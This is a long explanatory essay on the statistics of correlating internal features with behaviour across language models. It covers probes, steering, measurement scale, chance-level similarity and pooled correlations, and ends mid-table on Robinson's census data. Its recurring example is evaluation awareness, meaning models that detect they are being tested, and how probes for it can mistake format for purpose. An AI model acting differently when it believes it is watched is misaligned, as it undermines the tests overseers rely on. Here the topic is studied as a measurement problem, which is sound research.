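# What correlations between models can show about how internal features produce behaviour

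## What is being correlated, and four claims it may be asked to support

Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks, especially large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In one common design, researchers compare several models by measuring how strongly a concept shows up inside each one and how often each one displays some behaviour, then checking whether the two rise together. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, did this for 14 language models and found a correlation of 0.68 between a measure of internal structure and a measure of behaviour. Readers might use this correlation to make a forecast for a fifteenth model, to describe what happens from prompt to prompt inside any one of the 14, or to show that the internal structure produces the behaviour. Each use needs its own kind of data, for reasons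 that start with how researchers make the two measurements.

### Reading a concept from a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that when a text involves a concept, its activations lie further along that concept's direction.

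Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction representing "this is a test" in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They gave the model pairs of texts that differ in a single answer. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and the reply is "(A) Yes" in one copy and "(B) No" in the other. To get the direction, they took the average activations for the test-like copies, subtracted the average for the others, and scaled the result to a standard length. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activations with the direction (multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results), then averaged over the tokens. This score, called a projection, is a simple example of feature strength, a number for how strongly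 a concept is present in a model's activations.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a concept from activations. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe that Nguyen and colleagues built reached 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. So the direction picks up something real about the prompts, but that something may not be testing, because the name a researcher gives a direction is a hypothesis about what it represents. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that a standard probe labelled over 94 per cent of deployment prompts as evaluations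 when they came in the format of a benchmark, so that probe tracked layout more than purpose.

Unlike probing, steering and ablation change the model. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, a researcher could add the "this is a test" direction and check whether the answers start to mention being tested. Ablation removes a direction or a component to see what changes. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), for instance, sets selected neurons to zero and measures the change in the model's prediction error on held-out sentences.

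### From thousands of scores to one point per model

Comparing models means reducing each one to two numbers, one for the feature and one for the behaviour, so that each model becomes a single point on a graph. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open models. They used the same 16 pairs of prompts to extract a "this is a test" direction at every layer of every model. The feature number was the AUROC at the best layer, which exceeded 0.7 in all six. They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, sampled three answers to each, and had another language model, GPT-5.4, grade every answer from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness of being tested. The behaviour number was the share of answers graded above zero, which ranged from 0.17 per cent in Nemotron3-49B to 6.10 per cent in Olmo3-32B.

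The feature number can measure different things. An average projection measures how far a model's activations lie along a direction. An AUROC measures how well the direction separates two sets of prompts, and the separation can be perfect even when all the projections are tiny. Hsu and colleagues used a third measure. They extracted directions for 16 psychological traits and measured how closely the similarities among those directions matched the correlations among the same traits in 272 Taiwanese students. For their behaviour number, they gave a model one student's answers to a questionnaire, had it fill in other questionnaires as that student, and compared the correlations in its answers with the human ones.

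Boiling down also hides the structure of the data, which comes in levels:

- **Token.** Feature strength first exists here. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a prompt; Heidari and colleagues mostly used the last token alone.
- **Prompt.** One text, with one feature score and one answer (or a few).
- **Condition or language.** A batch of prompts with something in common. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, worked with 600 test examples in each of 15 African languages.
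- **Checkpoint.** A saved copy of a model at one stage of its training. Heidari and colleagues measured four for each Olmo model, from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the version with reasoning training.
- **Model.**
- **Model family.** Models that share a developer, an architecture and much of their training. The 14 models of Hsu and colleagues come from only two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

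Researchers usually run the same prompts through every model, so the nesting is not strict. But each score still belongs to one model, one checkpoint and one family, and scores from the same model tend to be similar.

The between-group variance share, η², is the fraction of a quantity's total variance that lies between groups. If texts are grouped by language, an η² of 0.9 means that differences between languages account for 90% of the variance in their scores. Two measures computed from the same activations can have very different η² values. Ogunade found that angular dispersion, roughly how widely a text's token activations fan out, varied mostly between languages, while effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions they fill, did not.

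### Three correlations and a slope

A correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, on a scale from −1 to 1. With data on many prompts in many models, a researcher can compute three correlations. The between-model correlation uses each model's averages over prompts, so each model contributes one point. The within-model correlation is calculated across prompts for a single model, and may then be averaged over models. The pooled correlation uses every prompt-and-model pair, so it mixes the between-model and within-model relationships.

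A correlation between people and a correlation within one person can have opposite signs. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) repeats a stock example from psychology: people who type faster make fewer typos, yet any one person makes more typos by speeding up. The two correlations can also differ in size. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) gives an invented data set of ten people with five measurements each, in which the within-person correlation is 0.96 but the correlation between people's averages is 0.13.

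Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found the same thing in real networks. They took three models trained on African languages and measured, for each pair of languages, how much closer a sentence lies to its own translation than to other sentences in the model's internal space. They then trained each model to spot names in one language and tested it in the other. Within each model, the two measures rose together, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.60, but when all 396 cases were pooled, the correlation was −0.18. This happened because AfriBERTa had the highest mean similarity score and the lowest mean performance, while Serengeti had the reverse. The pooled figure alone would suggest that better-aligned languages transfer worse, which was false in every model tested. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and Kievit, Frankenhuis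 and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is most likely when people apply a conclusion from one level to another.

A slope, unlike a correlation, gives the amount by which behaviour changes for each extra unit of the feature. If refusals rise by exactly one percentage point per unit, the correlation is 1 but the slope is small. If they rise by 20 points per unit on average, with wild scatter, the correlation is weak but the slope is large. Hsu and colleagues used both to describe their models' questionnaire answers. The correlation showed whether a model reproduced the pattern of which human traits go together, and the slope showed how strongly the model linked those traits compared with people. The slope was 1.53 in Qwen 14B Instruct, so the model exaggerated the human pattern by about half, and 0.52 in the smallest Qwen model. In a forecast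 for a new model, the slope determines the size of the predicted change, and the correlation indicates how reliable the prediction is.

### Four claims

Suppose that a study has found a strong between-model correlation. Somebody might cite it for any of these:

1. Feature strength predicts how much of the behaviour a new model will show.
2. Inside a model, prompts with more of the feature show more of the behaviour. This is the within-model claim.
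3. Changing the feature inside a model changes that model's behaviour. This is the within-model causal claim.
4. Differences in the feature explain why models differ in the behaviour.

The prediction about new models and the explanation of differences are model-level claims, meaning they concern whole models. A between-model correlation directly addresses only the prediction. An invented case shows how well the prediction can hold even when the two within-model claims fail.

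A developer might train four models, each on more safety data than the last, using transcripts in which an assistant is tested and refuses dangerous requests. The test scenes strengthen the "this is a test" direction, and the refusals separately widen the range of requests the model refuses. Within a model, the direction's strength varies with how test-like a prompt's wording is, while refusal depends only on what the user asks for. Test-like wording is equally common across all types of request.

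| Model | Average feature strength | Refusals, all prompts | Refusals, low-feature half | Refusals, high-feature half | Refusals after steering up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The correlation between models is exactly 1, so a fifth model with an average feature strength of 5 should refuse half of all requests, and it will if the developer uses the same recipe. Within any one model, however, feature strength doesn't predict which prompts the model refuses, and steering the feature has no effect. The forecast works because average feature strength and refusal rate both depend on the amount of safety material. It would fail if the developer removed the test scenes but kept the refusals.

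Something similar happens with people. *The relationship between linguistic expression in blog content and symptoms of depression* reports regressions that linked language to symptoms across a group of bloggers. When the researchers used the same regressions to track each blogger's symptoms over time, the correlations scattered around zero. For anxiety, the average correlation was negative among bloggers with at least ten assessments.

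Evidence can also support the within-model causal claim while giving almost no support to the within-model claim. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with answer grades prompt by prompt. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models it was lower than random directions achieved. This may partly reflect how few answers scored above zero. When only 6 per cent do, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.4. The probe did no better under a looser grading scheme that gave most answers from the trained Olmo models a positive score, although that scheme mainly rewarded talk about assigned roles. Steering towards the test-like side nevertheless raised the average grade in several models, by about 1.5 points on the 0-to-3 scale in Qwen3-8B and about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B.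 The two results need not conflict, because steering can move activations further than ordinary prompts do.

To explain why models differ, a feature must have a causal effect inside each model, and that effect must be large enough to account for the difference. Suppose one model refuses 30 percentage points more often than another and has one more unit of the feature. If adding a unit by steering raises refusals by 2 points, the feature accounts for only 2 of the 30 points. If the two models had equal feature strength, it would account for none of the gap, however large its effect inside each model.

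A between-model correlation may also link two behaviours rather than an internal feature and a behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gathered one headline number per model from each of six kinds of test on up to 37 open models. Only one of the 15 possible correlations was significant, and it was between two behaviours. Models that were better at telling evaluation transcripts from ordinary ones changed their answers less when a harmful request came in a new framing (−0.79). The internal probe signal had a correlation of only −0.11 with the same skill, so it would have been no use even for forecasting that skill.

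### Common causes and mediators

The difference between the invented developer's models and a case where the feature produces the behaviour is where the arrows go in the causal diagram. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second.

- Common cause: feature strength ← safety training → refusals
- Mediator: safety training → feature strength → refusals

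In the diagram with a common cause, safety training affects the feature and refusals by separate routes, so they correlate even though neither affects the other. Safety training is then a confounder for a researcher estimating the feature's own effect on refusals. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* defines a confounder as a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but outside the causal pathway between them. A mediator lies on the pathway and transmits the effect. In the diagram with a mediator, the feature has this role, so holding it fixed would stop safety training from changing refusals. Training can also affect refusals both through the feature and by other routes.

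Both diagrams can produce exactly the same table of averages. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* therefore requires the researcher to specify the causal diagram before the analysis, from knowledge of how the variables arise. Hsu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68, which became 0.69 when they controlled for model size, so size alone is unlikely to be a common cause. They still state that they have not shown that the directions they measured mediate the models' answers.

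## Whether feature strength can be compared between models at all

A between-model correlation assumes that feature strength is measured on the same scale in every model, so that a model scoring 4 should have more of the concept than a model scoring 2. But each model has its own activations and its own version of the feature's direction, and nothing in training puts them on a shared scale.

### Why raw projections have no common unit

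The projection of a model's activations on a direction of length 1 equals the length of the activations (their norm) times the cosine of the angle between the two. A high projection can mean that the activations point towards the concept, or just that they are long.

Norms depend on several things unrelated to any concept, such as a model's width, the number of activations per token. If each activation is about 1 in size, the norm is about 32 in a model of width 1,024 and 64 in a model of width 4,096. Norms also depend on depth, because each layer of a typical language model adds its outputs to a running total, the residual stream. If the stream is the sum of n outputs of equal size at right angles to one another, its norm is √n times that of a single output, so it is ten times as large after 100 additions as after one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that cancels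 this growth by rescaling the stream by 1/√n. In the experiments in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), norms in standard models reached up to 120 times those in a design built to ignore norm.

This size has little effect on the model's behaviour. Most current designs rescale each token's activations to a standard size before each layer receives them. If an engineer multiplied everything that such a model writes to its residual stream by ten, every layer would still receive the same input and the model would give the same answer to every prompt, but all its projections would be ten times as large. Among the invented developer's four models, rescaling only model A in this way would change the between-model correlation from 1 to −0.61 without changing what any model does.

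Steering experiments suggest how much scales differ between models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports that steering Llama-8B took multiples of 5 to 25, while Qwen-7B needed 100 to 250. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a strength of 2 in a Llama model had the same qualitative effects as 60 in a Qwen model, and each strength was the same fraction of its model's norm. That study also reports a norm of about 430 at one layer of Qwen with weights stored at 4-bit precision, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. It attributes the gap to the precision, which would mean that even compressing a model changes the scale on which its feature strengths are measured.

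Comparing models in mismatched units can help to produce a convincing but spurious trend. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* describes steering five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with the same raw coefficient. The effect rose steadily with size, as if larger models were easier to steer. But the added vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the model's norm, with no clear relation to size. The researchers then fixed the vector's length as a fraction of each model's norm and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. The slope became 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which is compatible with either no trend or a moderate one. The original trend depended on using the raw coefficient, a particular measure of the effect and a single fixed layer together, and correcting any one of these choices removed it.

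### What the usual remedies remove

Dividing a projection by the norm gives a cosine, which doesn't depend on the activations' length but also discards any information that length carried. Another problem is that activations inside a model tend to point in broadly the same direction. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts that standard deviation at 0.016 for UniAR, a model that handles text and images, yet two randomly chosen text activations from its middle layers have an average cosine of 0.75. This average also varies between models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found values from 0.491 in Mistral 7B to 0.997 in Gemma-3 1B across twelve small models. If a concept's direction lies partly along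 the shared component, every prompt gets a high cosine, and how high varies between models.

Subtracting the average activation before taking the cosine helps with this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why the average is a poor thing to measure. When 1 was added to every activation of a set of neurons, the cosine could no longer match neurons to their concepts, while every other metric stayed the same. Yet the next layer could cancel such a constant, leaving the network's output unchanged.

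A few oversized dimensions can also dominate a cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces this problem through earlier work, including a repair that standardises each dimension. Oversized tokens cause similar trouble. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared models on a geometric measure and found only Gemma-3-12b above a reference level. The norm of that model's first token had an 11-fold spike. Once the tokens were given equal norms, all 16 models in the full set were below the reference level. In a correlation between the original measure and behaviour, Gemma-3-12b would have been a very influential point because of a single token.

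Standardising within a model means subtracting that model's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three prompts score 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 20, 40 and 60 in another. After standardising, they score −1, 0 and 1 in both. This doesn't change correlations within a model, because shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't affect a correlation. But it gives every model an average of zero, which leaves no differences between models' averages to correlate with behaviour. Standardising removes differences in the models' units along with any real differences in how much of the concept they have.

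A less drastic version takes the mean and standard deviation from a separate set of neutral prompts. If neutral prompts average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts of interest average 5, the model scores 3. A model whose values are all ten times larger also scores 3, as it should. This method can preserve differences between models, but only if the neutral prompts are equally neutral for all of them. If those prompts already activate the concept to varying degrees in one model, that model will have a large standard deviation and so a low score, however strongly it represents the concept.

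A probe's AUROC depends only on the order of its scores, so their unit and zero point don't affect it. It also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so it can't rank models that have all reached the maximum of 1. Below 1, it depends on the choice of prompts as well as the model, because the two classes' scores usually overlap more when the prompts are more varied.

Researchers can also score the same text on directions for unrelated concepts and measure how far the score for the concept of interest exceeds those scores. This removes the effect of anything that raises all the scores together, such as long activation vectors or a shared component. But it also removes any real difference between models in how strongly they represent all concepts. The result depends on which unrelated concepts the researcher picks, and it is better evidence that a concept is present than of how strongly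 it is represented.

### Chance scores that grow with a model's size

Scores for the similarity between two networks' representations can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such artefacts, one from width and one from depth. Deeper models tend to be wider, so the artefacts usually occur together, and in a between-model study they would correlate with any behaviour that changes with size.

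The width artefact affects measures such as linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1. A researcher feeds the same n inputs to two networks and stores the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Up to a constant that cancels, XᵀY holds the covariance of every dimension of one network with every dimension of the other.

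Now suppose that both tables contain independent random noise with variance 1, so that the networks have nothing in common. Each covariance is zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1), because a finite sample always shows some accidental covariance. Squares can't cancel. If both networks have width d, there are d² of them, and the numerator comes to about d²/n. In the denominator, the covariance table of each network with itself has d diagonal entries close to 1, which contribute d, and about d² accidental ones, which contribute another d²/n. So

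CKA by chance ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

When the width d is much smaller than the number of inputs n, two unrelated networks would score roughly d/n, which matches the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derive. With 1,024 inputs, they would score about 0.11 at width 128, 0.50 at width 1,024 and 0.80 at width 4,096.

Even if two networks share real signal, with a true CKA of 0.25 for example, the measured value still rises towards 1 as width grows with n held fixed. Representational similarity analysis, which correlates two lists of pairwise distances, had a chance level near zero at every width that Gröger and colleagues tried. Hsu and colleagues compared trait directions with human correlations in roughly this way, so width alone is unlikely to have inflated their result. For a single cosine between random directions, extra width makes large chance values rarer. A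 cosine of 0.05 is 1.6 standard deviations from zero at width 1,024 and 3.2 at width 4,096.

The depth artefact comes from reporting the best layer, as Heidari and colleagues did for their probes. Suppose that a model has M layers and that each one's score is pure chance, with mean μ and a spread set by σ. For well-behaved scores, the probability that a given layer exceeds μ by t or more is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one layer does so is at most M times that. This bound drops below 1 only when

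t > σ√(2 ln M),

and beyond that point it falls away quickly. The best score therefore lies, on average, no more than slightly above μ + σ√(2 ln M). The derivation doesn't require the layers to be independent. When two networks are compared layer by layer, M is the number of layer pairs, so it grows from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer ones, and √(2 ln M) grows from 3.2 to 3.9.

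The same thing happens with a probe. With 50 test prompts and 50 ordinary ones, the AUROC of a meaningless direction averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers were independent, the best of 16 layers would average 0.60 and the best of 80 would average 0.64. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which shrinks the gap, but the deeper model still gets a higher score for a feature that neither model has. The gap would be larger with fewer prompts.

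### Removing the chance level by shuffling

Instead of relying on formulas for chance, Gröger and colleagues estimate it from the data:

1. Compute the similarity score for the two networks.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that the first network's activations for one input are paired with the second network's activations for another. Recompute the score.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones and take the value 95 per cent of the way up (the 191st of 201) as the threshold τ.
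5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

Shuffling destroys the correspondence between inputs but keeps each network's width and the spread of its activations, so the shuffled scores are inflated by the same amount as the real one. Suppose a pair of wide networks scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80, and a pair of narrow ones scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.11. After calibration, the wide pair scores 0.25 and the narrow pair scores higher, at 0.33.

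If a study reports the best layer pair, the researcher has to repeat the search for that pair on every shuffle. This means applying each shuffle to all the layers, recording the best pair's score, and comparing the real best score with these shuffled best scores. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation. For probes, the researcher can shuffle the labels "test" and "ordinary" among the prompts, refit the probe at every layer, and record the best AUROC each time. If the prompts come in matched pairs, the researcher should shuffle labels only within pairs, because the method assumes that the shuffled items are interchangeable.

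Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks converge on similar representations as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues ran 1,024 images through vision models from five families and the matching texts through language models from three, which gave 204 pairs of models. For each similarity measure, they correlated the pairs' scores with the language model's capability.

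| Measure | What it compares | Trend with capability, raw | Trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Overall geometry, with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | How well one representation can be rotated onto the other (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | How many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both | 0.85 | 0.84 |

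After calibration, the trends in overall geometry shrank or vanished, but the trend in neighbours remained. The expected share of common neighbours between unrelated networks is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever their width, so there was little inflation to remove. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, which suggests that its raw trend of 0.65 came mostly from searching more layers in deeper models. Linear CKA still has a calibrated trend of 0.45, so the paper's phrase "largely disappears" fits some measures better than others. All 204 pairs also remained more similar than chance would explain. But calibration removed most of the evidence that this similarity grows with capability, which is the kind of claim that between-model correlations are used to support.

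Calibration gives scores a common zero but not a common unit, and a calibrated score of 0.4 need not represent twice as much of anything as a calibrated score of 0.2.

### One label, two features

Even a perfect unit would not make feature strength comparable between models if a direction with the same name detected different things in each. The probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* mistakenly tracked layout because of its training data. In the usual data for an evaluation-awareness probe, the tests are benchmark questions in a rigid layout and the ordinary prompts are casual messages from users. Purpose and format vary together, so a probe can succeed by detecting either one.

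The study used a 2×2 design to separate a prompt's format from whether it was a test. The benchmark-format tests were standard exam questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. The casual tests were opening lines from a dialogue-comprehension dataset, and the casual user requests came from real chatbot conversations. A language model produced the benchmark-format requests by rewriting user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual requests, matched for length. A second probe was trained on all four cells. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations at layer 24.

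| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual | User requests, casual | User requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Trained on all four | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe tracked format in every column. Results were similar at the other layers tested, from 8 to 31. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding more to the template than to the style.

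The second probe did much better, but its success is harder to interpret because it was tested on new prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, and may have learned to recognise the sources. An opening line from a dialogue dataset is also a weak example of a test. Neither problem undermines the finding that the standard probe failed, although the study covers only one model.

Comparing models is risky because the mixture of format and purpose in the direction may differ from one model to the next. One model's direction might reflect almost only layout, while another's also reflects purpose to a large degree. Their scores could then have the same units but measure different things. This problem also applies to studies of how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Running the four-cell test on every model would at least show which ones have a direction that follows format.

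### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare questionnaire scores between countries. They call the property they need measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, treat it as a precondition for comparing group averages. The standard analysis assumes that a person's answer to a question follows

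answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

As *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, the loading is the effect of the trait on the answer, and the intercept is the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

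- **Configural.** The same questions measure the trait in every group. Without this, there is nothing to compare.
- **Metric.** The loadings are also equal, so one extra unit of the trait means the same everywhere. This permits comparisons of slopes.
- **Scalar.** The intercepts are equal too. This permits comparisons of averages.

Measurement invariance can be applied here by treating models as the groups and feature scores as the answers. A probe that detects format in one model and purpose in another then fails at the configural level. Different activation norms produce different loadings, and a shared component in the activations shifts the intercept. A between-model correlation uses averages, so by this standard it needs scalar invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the same rule to questionnaires given to language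 models, and *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, includes a personality test that fails it. The failures can be large. *GYROval* (2026) cites Meyer and colleagues' comparison of 56 models with human samples, in which response bias accounted for 9–16 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 81–90 per cent in the models'.

The political scientist Christian Welzel, who created the index GYROval uses to measure cultural values, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, but Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Researchers can rarely test for invariance in interpretability studies, because the test requires several measures of each trait and a study with one direction per concept has only one. With a single score, a higher intercept can't be distinguished from more of the trait. A researcher could get around this by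 extracting the direction from several unrelated sets of prompts and checking whether the models keep the same order each time.

*Assessing inter-individual differences with task-related functional neuroimaging* (Lebreton and colleagues, 2019) examines whether brain signals use the same scale in different people, which affects studies that correlate signal size with behaviour across people. Suppose that Anna would pay between €0 and €10 for various snacks, and Ben between €0 and €2. If every brain uses the same scale, say one unit of signal per euro, Anna's signal varies by 10 units and Ben's by 2, and a researcher who measures signal per euro would find no difference between them. If each brain instead stretches its signal to fit the person's range, both signals vary by 10 units, and the same researcher would find that Ben's changes five times as much per euro. A researcher who measures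 the total variation would find a difference only in the first case. Evidence from four imaging studies on how the prefrontal cortex represents value favoured the stretched scale.

A researcher could run a similar check on language models by writing prompts with zero, one, two or more explicit signs of being a test, and measuring how much the projection rises per sign in each model. If the rise differs between models, their raw projections are not on a common scale. Converting each projection into an equivalent number of signs would put them on one, but it would also erase any real difference in how sensitive the models are to those signs. Later layers might also still respond differently to the same converted score.

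## How a pooled correlation mixes two different relationships

Suppose every model's feature strength is on the same scale. A researcher who gives 1,000 prompts to each of ten models has 10,000 pairs of scores. The researcher might calculate one correlation from all of them, because 10,000 points look like more evidence than ten model averages. This pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the between-model and within-model correlations, and the weights depend on how far apart the models' average scores are. It can be strongly positive even when the relationship inside every model is negative.

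### Splitting the covariance

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Write x for the feature and y for the behaviour. The deviation of a single prompt's feature score from the overall mean has two parts:

score − overall mean = (model's mean − overall mean) + (score − model's mean).

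The first part is the same for all of a model's prompts, and the second differs from prompt to prompt. The behaviour splits in the same way. Multiplying the two deviations gives four products, two of which pair a model-level part with a prompt-level part. Within any one model, the model-level part is constant and the prompt-level parts add up to zero, so these mixed products cancel. What remains is

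total covariance = between-model covariance + within-model covariance.

Using x twice instead of x and y splits the variance of x in the same way, and η_x² is the between-model share of that variance. If x has standard deviation s, its between-model part has standard deviation η_x·s and its within-model part has √(1−η_x²)·s. Each covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so dividing everything by the total standard deviations of x and y gives

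r = η_x·η_y·r_between + √((1−η_x²)(1−η_y²))·r_within.

Here r_between weights each model by its number of prompts, and r_within is the correlation of the prompt-level parts over all models. When every model has the same number of prompts and the same spread of scores, r_within is the unweighted average of the models' own correlations.

An invented example with three models shows how the terms combine.

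| Model | Feature strength on three prompts | Behaviour on the same prompts | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 and 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 and 8 |

The feature and the behaviour both have an overall mean of 5. The three models' averages differ from it by −3, 0 and 3. Squaring these differences and counting each three times, once per prompt, gives 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. Within each model, the scores differ from the model's average by −1, 0 and 1, so their squares add up to 2 per model and 6 in total. The products of the feature and behaviour differences also add up to 54 between models, but they add up to −6 within models because behaviour falls whenever the feature rises.

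| | Between models | Within models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviations, feature | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Squared deviations, behaviour | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Products of deviations | 54 | −6 | 48 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The pooled correlation is 48/60 = 0.8. Both η² values are 54/60 = 0.9, so the formula also gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In all three models, the prompt with the most of the feature shows the least of the behaviour, even though the pooled correlation is strongly positive.

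The pooled correlation of 0.8 comes from the distance between the models' averages. If we moved those averages closer together and changed nothing within each model, we could get almost any pooled correlation.

| Gap between neighbouring models' averages | η² | Between-model correlation | Within-model correlation | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
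| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |

So two research groups could study the same feature, find the same relationships at both levels and still report pooled correlations of opposite sign, just because one chose a more varied set of models.

The two weights add up to 1 only if η_x and η_y are equal. Otherwise they add up to less, and the pooled correlation can be weaker than both the between-model and within-model correlations. Suppose 90 per cent of the variance in feature strength lies between models, perhaps because their activations differ in length, but only 10 per cent of the variance in behaviour does. Both weights are then √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If the correlation is 0.5 both between and within models, the pooled correlation is only 0.3.

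### Why averages correlate more strongly than single answers

A between-model correlation can be far higher than a within-model one even when the same relationship holds at both levels, because averaging over many prompts removes noise.

Suppose behaviour rises by one point for each unit of the feature, both within each model and between models, and each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Feature strength has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts within a model, and the models' true average feature strengths also have a standard deviation of 1. Within a model, the feature contributes a variance of 1 to behaviour and the noise contributes 100, so the correlation is √(1/101), or about 0.10. Averaging over n prompts divides the variance of the noise by n but leaves the differences between the models' true averages unchanged.

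| Prompts per model | Expected between-model correlation, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

The slope is 1 in every row, so a researcher could raise the correlation from 0.32 to 0.95 by running more prompts without finding a stronger effect. The 0.95 figure is relevant to forecasting the average behaviour of a new model. The relevant figure for identifying which answers to worry about within a model is 0.10, and running more prompts won't improve it.

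Language models' behaviour is often this noisy, because a single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Heidari and colleagues found signs of test awareness 36 times as often in their highest-scoring model (6.10 per cent of answers) as in their lowest. But if we pool equal numbers of answers from those two models, knowing which model wrote an answer accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance in whether it shows any awareness. The other 97 per cent is variation among answers from the same model, which a graph of model averages leaves out.

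### Robinson's census figures

Social scientists met this problem when they had statistics on areas but wanted to know about people. In the best-known demonstration, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson compared correlations at several levels of the 1930 United States census. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, quoted in Gelman's *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the idea further back, to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

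Robinson used the term "ecological correlation" for a correlation between the averages or percentages of groups. A between-model correlation is therefore ecological, with models as the groups. Using data on 97 million people aged ten or over, he correlated illiteracy with being Black, and separately with being born abroad, across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

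| Correlation of illiteracy with | Persons | States | Divisions |
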